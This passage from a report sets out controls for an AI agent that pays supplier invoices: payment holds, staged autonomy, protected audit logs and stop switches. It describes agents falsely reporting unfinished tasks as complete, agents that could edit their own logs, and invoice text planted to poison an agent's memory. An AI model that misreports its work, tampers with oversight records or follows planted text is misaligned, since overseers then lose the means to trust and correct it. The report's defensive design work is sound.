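Another method relies on the model's confidence. Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026) describes how PredictAP, a company that automates invoice coding, sends invoices to people when its model has low confidence in the supplier, property or account. The post, by a researcher who works with PredictAP, warns that confidence scores can be accurate on average and still wrong for a particular invoice. Suppose a model gives each of 100 invoices a 90% confidence score, then gets all 90 from regular suppliers right and all ten from new suppliers wrong. The score matches the model's overall accuracy but is far too high for new suppliers.

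The box company should therefore fix its thresholds in advance. It should send more invoices to a person when confidence is low, but never fewer because confidence is high. Pan and Hou use a similar one-way rule, under which a task can move up a tier while it runs but the agent doing the work can't move it back down.

### Holding payments

After the check and any human approval, the payment system holds each payment for two working days. Anyone in accounts can cancel it during that time. Many suppliers allow 30 days to pay, so the delay usually costs nothing except an occasional early-payment discount. Urgent payments need an exception, which only a person should be able to grant.

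Getting money back after release is much less reliable. Nacha sets the rules for the network that carries many American bank transfers. According to its *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), a company must reverse a payment within five banking days of settlement and only for specific errors, including duplicates, wrong recipients and wrong amounts. A payment for boxes that never arrived may involve none of these errors, because the money went to the account the company chose, in the amount it ordered. Even when a reversal is permitted, the receiving bank doesn't have to process it, and may return it if the account is empty.

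During a hold, the money is still in the company's own account, and the company can cancel the payment without another bank's help. Once the payment has gone out, much of the money can be lost. Business email compromise, which often involves false invoices or changed bank details, caused $3 billion in losses in 2025, according to IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the centre's recovery team handled 3,900 fraud cases that year, involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and froze $679 million of it, so more than 40% was lost even in cases that reached the team.

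### What a lower limit costs

A hold only helps if somebody looks before it ends. If a fault starts just after a review and makes every payment wrong, the most the company can lose before the next review is:

$$\text{greatest loss} = \text{daily limit} \times \max(0,\ \text{days between reviews} - \text{days held})$$

Suppose that of the 40 daily invoices, 24 are for up to $1,000 (totalling $12,000), ten are for $1,000 to $5,000 ($25,000), five are for $5,000 to $20,000 ($55,000) and one is larger. A careful approval takes ten minutes. The company caps the amount the agent can pay each day without approval a little above the normal total, and reviews those payments every five working days.

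| A person approves payments over | Approval time per day | Daily limit for the rest | Greatest loss without a hold | Greatest loss with a two-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 10 minutes | $100,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| $5,000 | 1 hour | $40,000 | $200,000 | $120,000 |
| $1,000 | 2 hours 40 minutes | $15,000 | $75,000 | $45,000 |

Lowering the threshold from $20,000 to $5,000 takes another 50 minutes a day and reduces the greatest loss under the hold by $180,000. Lowering it further to $1,000 takes another 100 minutes a day and reduces that loss by only another $75,000.

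Reviewing more often costs even less. If someone reviews payments every two days, the two-day hold reduces the greatest loss to zero in every row, because no payment leaves before a review. This assumes that the reviewer recognises the fault and that the approved payments are correct. Either assumption could be wrong, so the daily limit is still necessary.

### Widening and narrowing the agent's role

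The agent begins by drafting payments for a clerk to make. Even this can save time. *Production-grade AI agents for financial compliance* (Phillippi and Cui, 2026) reports that agents at the payments company Stripe cut compliance review time by 26% while people kept the final decision. The figure doesn't measure whether the decisions improved.

The company could reasonably keep the agent at the drafting stage, following the six agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. If it goes further, it should first let the agent pay invoices of up to $1,000 from known suppliers, then raise the limit to $5,000.

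Oversight requires measuring the results of each step. A clerk's approval is weak evidence that a draft was correct, because reviewers can get into the habit of approving. It's better to have a second clerk process the same invoices without seeing the agent's work, then compare the results. By the usual rule of thumb, if 600 invoices checked this way show no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 0.5%. At ten minutes per invoice, those checks take 100 hours.

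| Invoice size | Invoices per day | Working days to reach 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 24 | 25 |
| $1,000 to $5,000 | 10 | 60 |
| $5,000 to $20,000 | 5 | 120 |

Evidence therefore accumulates most slowly for large invoices, where errors cost the most, and a manager in a hurry will be tempted to rely on results from small ones.

An agent's permissions should be reduced faster than they are expanded. A payment to a wrong account could return the agent to drafting immediately, and two duplicate payments in a month could move it back one step. ASD's ACSC recommends restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. A person should decide whether to restore them, and only after seeing new results.

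The software company C3 AI followed a similar path when it tried an invoice agent on its own books, as described in *How C3 AI's Finance Team Automated Invoice Triage Inside Its SOX Controls* (Levi, 2026). The agent started with a narrow group of invoices under heavy human review, and in July 2026 a person still reviewed most invoices. The team set the thresholds so that the agent skips a doubtful invoice instead of posting it, since a clerk can process a skipped invoice by hand.

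### The audit log

Each action that changes something needs a record that an outsider could follow years later. Koch and Wellbrock propose a minimum set of evidence for such actions, and most of the fields below are based on it.

| Field | What it records | Entry for the box invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event, time and sender | Supplier's email, with a link to the original |
| Data read | Each record, and its version when the agent read it | Invoice; contract version 3, at $4.00; receipt for 3,100 boxes |
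| Action | The tool and the exact values sent to it | Pay $12,400 to the account on file |
| Authority used | The agent identity, whom it acted for and the permission | Invoice agent, for the accounts department |
| Check result | The rule, its version and the decision | Payment rule, version 7: refer to a person |
| Approver | The person, the time and what they saw | Supervisor, who saw the invoice, contract and receipt |
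| Outcome | The other system's own reference | The bank's payment number and settlement date |

A shared run number connects the entries for one invoice, and each entry also records the versions of the agent and model.

Recording the version of the data matters most when somebody has tampered with the data. If an attacker raises the contract price to $4.60, a log entry that reads only "price matches contract" looks normal. An entry that lists contract version 4, created two days before the invoice arrived, gives a reviewer a reason to open version 3. Koch and Wellbrock describe a similar gap in approvals, where a log contains an approval but doesn't identify who gave it or what the records showed at the time.

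The outcome has to come from the bank, because an agent can report that it has finished when it hasn't. When Pan and Hou removed the model that checks results, 15.1% of the tasks that agents marked complete were incomplete.

C3 AI also records its agent's reasons for each choice, which Levi considers a higher standard of evidence than the manual process it replaced. The recorded reasons can help an auditor decide where to look, but they may not be why the agent made the choice, so the company should rely on the other fields when the two conflict.

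### Who reads the log, and who can change it

The agent's owner reads refusals, cancellations and unusual payments every day. An accountant outside the owner's team reviews a sample every two days, before the hold ends. Each month, someone in finance compares the whole log with the bank statement to find any payments missing from the log.

A program that neither the agent nor its owner controls should draw the sample at random. Suppose the accountant checks 20 payments a week and a fault affects 5% of them. The chance of seeing at least one bad payment is:

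$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Over four weeks, the chance rises to about 98%. These chances assume that the accountant recognises every error. The company can test this by adding invoices with known mistakes, provided the payment system blocks them from release. If the accountant catches only half of the planted mistakes, the weekly chance drops to about 40%. The company should also choose some payments deliberately, such as the first one to a new supplier, because a random sample will often miss rare cases.

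The agent must not be able to edit the log. If it could, a mistaken agent or an attacker using its account could remove the evidence. The gateway should write the entries instead. ASD's ACSC recommends denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

Logs also need protection from administrators. OWASP, a nonprofit-led community that publishes free security guidance, recommends cryptographically signed logs that nobody can alter. In *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, Velida applies this advice to an agent built as a personal project, but admits that administrators could still change its logs. Storage that allows new entries but not edits or deletions would prevent this. The logs will also contain bank details and contract terms, so the company has to restrict who can read them.

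### Changes and retirement

When a company approves an agent, it approves the version it tested. Velida points out that a model update can change which tools an agent calls even though its instructions stay the same, and the answers may still look plausible for weeks.

The box company can keep 300 old invoices with known answers, including ones with the fuel surcharge, rejected goods and a changed bank account. It reruns them whenever it changes the model, a tool, the instructions or a payment rule, then compares the new version with the old one on live invoices before letting the new version make payments. If the results get worse, it returns to the old version.

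Updates to supporting software need the same caution. In March 2026, a compromised version of LiteLLM, a component that many agent frameworks use to reach language models, was available for three hours. People downloaded it nearly 47,000 times, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. A company that waited a day before installing updates would have avoided the compromised version, although waiting also delays urgent fixes.

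Some invoice systems change too often for this routine. PredictAP, for example, retrains its models daily on customers' corrections. Northeastern University warns that a system that learns too quickly may copy a reviewer's mistake. A company using such a product could automatically run a smaller set of test invoices each night and stop unattended payments the next morning if the results get worse.

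An agent that has done nothing for 90 days should lose its access unless its owner can explain why it is still needed. To retire an agent, the company first revokes its tokens, including those held by outside suppliers, then removes its triggers and account but keeps its logs.

### Stopping the agent

The company needs one control that stops new invoices from starting the agent, revokes its credentials and freezes the payments on hold. Velida's agent has its own identity, separate from the application's, so disabling that identity makes the agent's next tool call fail while everything else keeps running. If the two shared an account, disabling it would also stop the application.

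Velida's switch is manual, so someone has to notice a problem before using it. It also needs testing, because some services keep accepting a token until it expires. Every three months, the box company could stop the agent during working hours, record the time of its last successful action and check whether any payments went out afterwards.

The drill should include processing invoices by hand. Forty invoices at ten minutes each take six hours and 40 minutes, so the company needs enough trained clerks to do almost a full day of extra work. If it has cut those jobs, managers may hesitate to use the switch.

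### When every entry in the log is valid

Suppose the attacker who raises the box price to $4.60 does it through a buyer's account, and the supervisor approves the next invoice because it matches the contract. Every entry in the log shows an authorised action. The company discovers the change when somebody compares the stored contract with the signed paper copy.

The response has to rely on records outside the workflow:

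1. Stop the agent, freeze held payments, and copy the log and stored prompts before anyone deletes them.
2. Compare the log with the signed contract, the bank statement, the warehouse's count and the supplier's own account of what it is owed.
3. Find the earliest record that doesn't agree, which here is version 4 of the contract.
4. Identify the account that created it, and list everything that account has done since, in every system.
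5. Replace its credentials, cancel or recall the wrong payments, and tell the people affected.
6. Have clerks reprocess the affected invoices, and restart the agent at the drafting stage.

ASD's ACSC advises companies to develop and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. It recommends finding causes with CAST, which examines how the parts of a system interacted instead of looking for one broken part. CAST suits this case because the agent, the payment rule and the supervisor all did what the company expected. In a practice exercise, the company could give investigators a log with only valid entries and one planted price change, and time how long they take to find the change.

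### Costs and evidence

Few of these measures have had a test in an accounts department.

| Measure | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Register and search | Staff time, and useful agents that stop | Expert advice; surveys show that many lists are incomplete |
| Review by tier | Pan and Hou report needless objections to 5–8% of reviewed tasks | One live platform, tested by the people who built it |
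| Human approval | Ten minutes per payment in this example | Experiments, in which people missed many bad actions |
| Payment hold | Some lost discounts | Bank rules and fraud recovery figures; no trial with agents |
| Staged autonomy | 100 hours of checking per step | Expert advice, and Levi's account without error rates |
| Protected log | Storage, security and reading time | Expert advice; C3 AI's internal auditors accepted its version |
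| Stop control and drills | Spare clerks and interrupted work | Expert advice; Velida built one for a personal project |
| Incident exercises | Investigators' time | Expert advice |

The hold is worth including even though no trial has tested it, because it follows directly from how bank transfers work. Staged autonomy depends much more on judgement, since nobody has shown that 600 checked invoices is the right number for an agent that may fail all at once.

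### Six agencies, OWASP and C3 AI

The agencies' guidance contains more than 100 recommendations. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that the guidance has no legal force but may influence what regulators expect. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks: hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities, compromised components, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploited human trust, and rogue agents.

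| | Six agencies | OWASP | C3 AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the agent | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Restricted environments and least privilege | A narrow group of real invoices |
| Role of people | Approve high-impact actions | Can be misled by polished explanations | Handle exceptions permanently |
| Log | The agent can't write to it | Signed and unalterable | Reasons for every invoice |
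| After a failure | Tested response and rollback | Stop switch, revoked credentials, quarantine | A person takes over doubtful invoices |

The OWASP entries on limits, logs and failures come from its guidelines on rogue agents, which Velida quotes.

The agencies and OWASP agree on most controls, but their agreement isn't independent. The agencies tell companies to use OWASP's material when they assess threats, and OWASP says national cybersecurity agencies reviewed its list. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks on the list are "not theoretical risks", but their announcement names a specific case for only six. The evidence has since improved, as Help Net Security reports that OWASP's 2026 review found documented flaws, warnings or breaches for nearly every category. However, 28 of the 53 agent projects the review tracks are for programming, so its findings may apply less to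 accounts work.

The box company's design doesn't address one risk on OWASP's list. If the agent keeps notes about suppliers, text planted in one invoice could influence how it handles the next. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines this risk as corrupting stored context to bias later reasoning and actions. The agent should therefore start each invoice without notes from earlier ones and take the supplier's history from the company's own records.

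C3 AI's account is the closest to real invoice work, but C3 AI sells the product and the post gives no error rates. The published text still had notes asking the author for them. Levi also describes an agent that posts invoices, and a posted invoice is easier to correct than a payment.

The agencies and C3 AI differ most over where to start. A company that follows the agencies strictly would choose a less sensitive task first. C3 AI began with accounts payable, although Levi calls it one of the riskiest places for an AI agent, and had people review most of the work. If the box company prefers to start with invoices, it should at least keep its agent from paying anyone until the second clerk's results are in.
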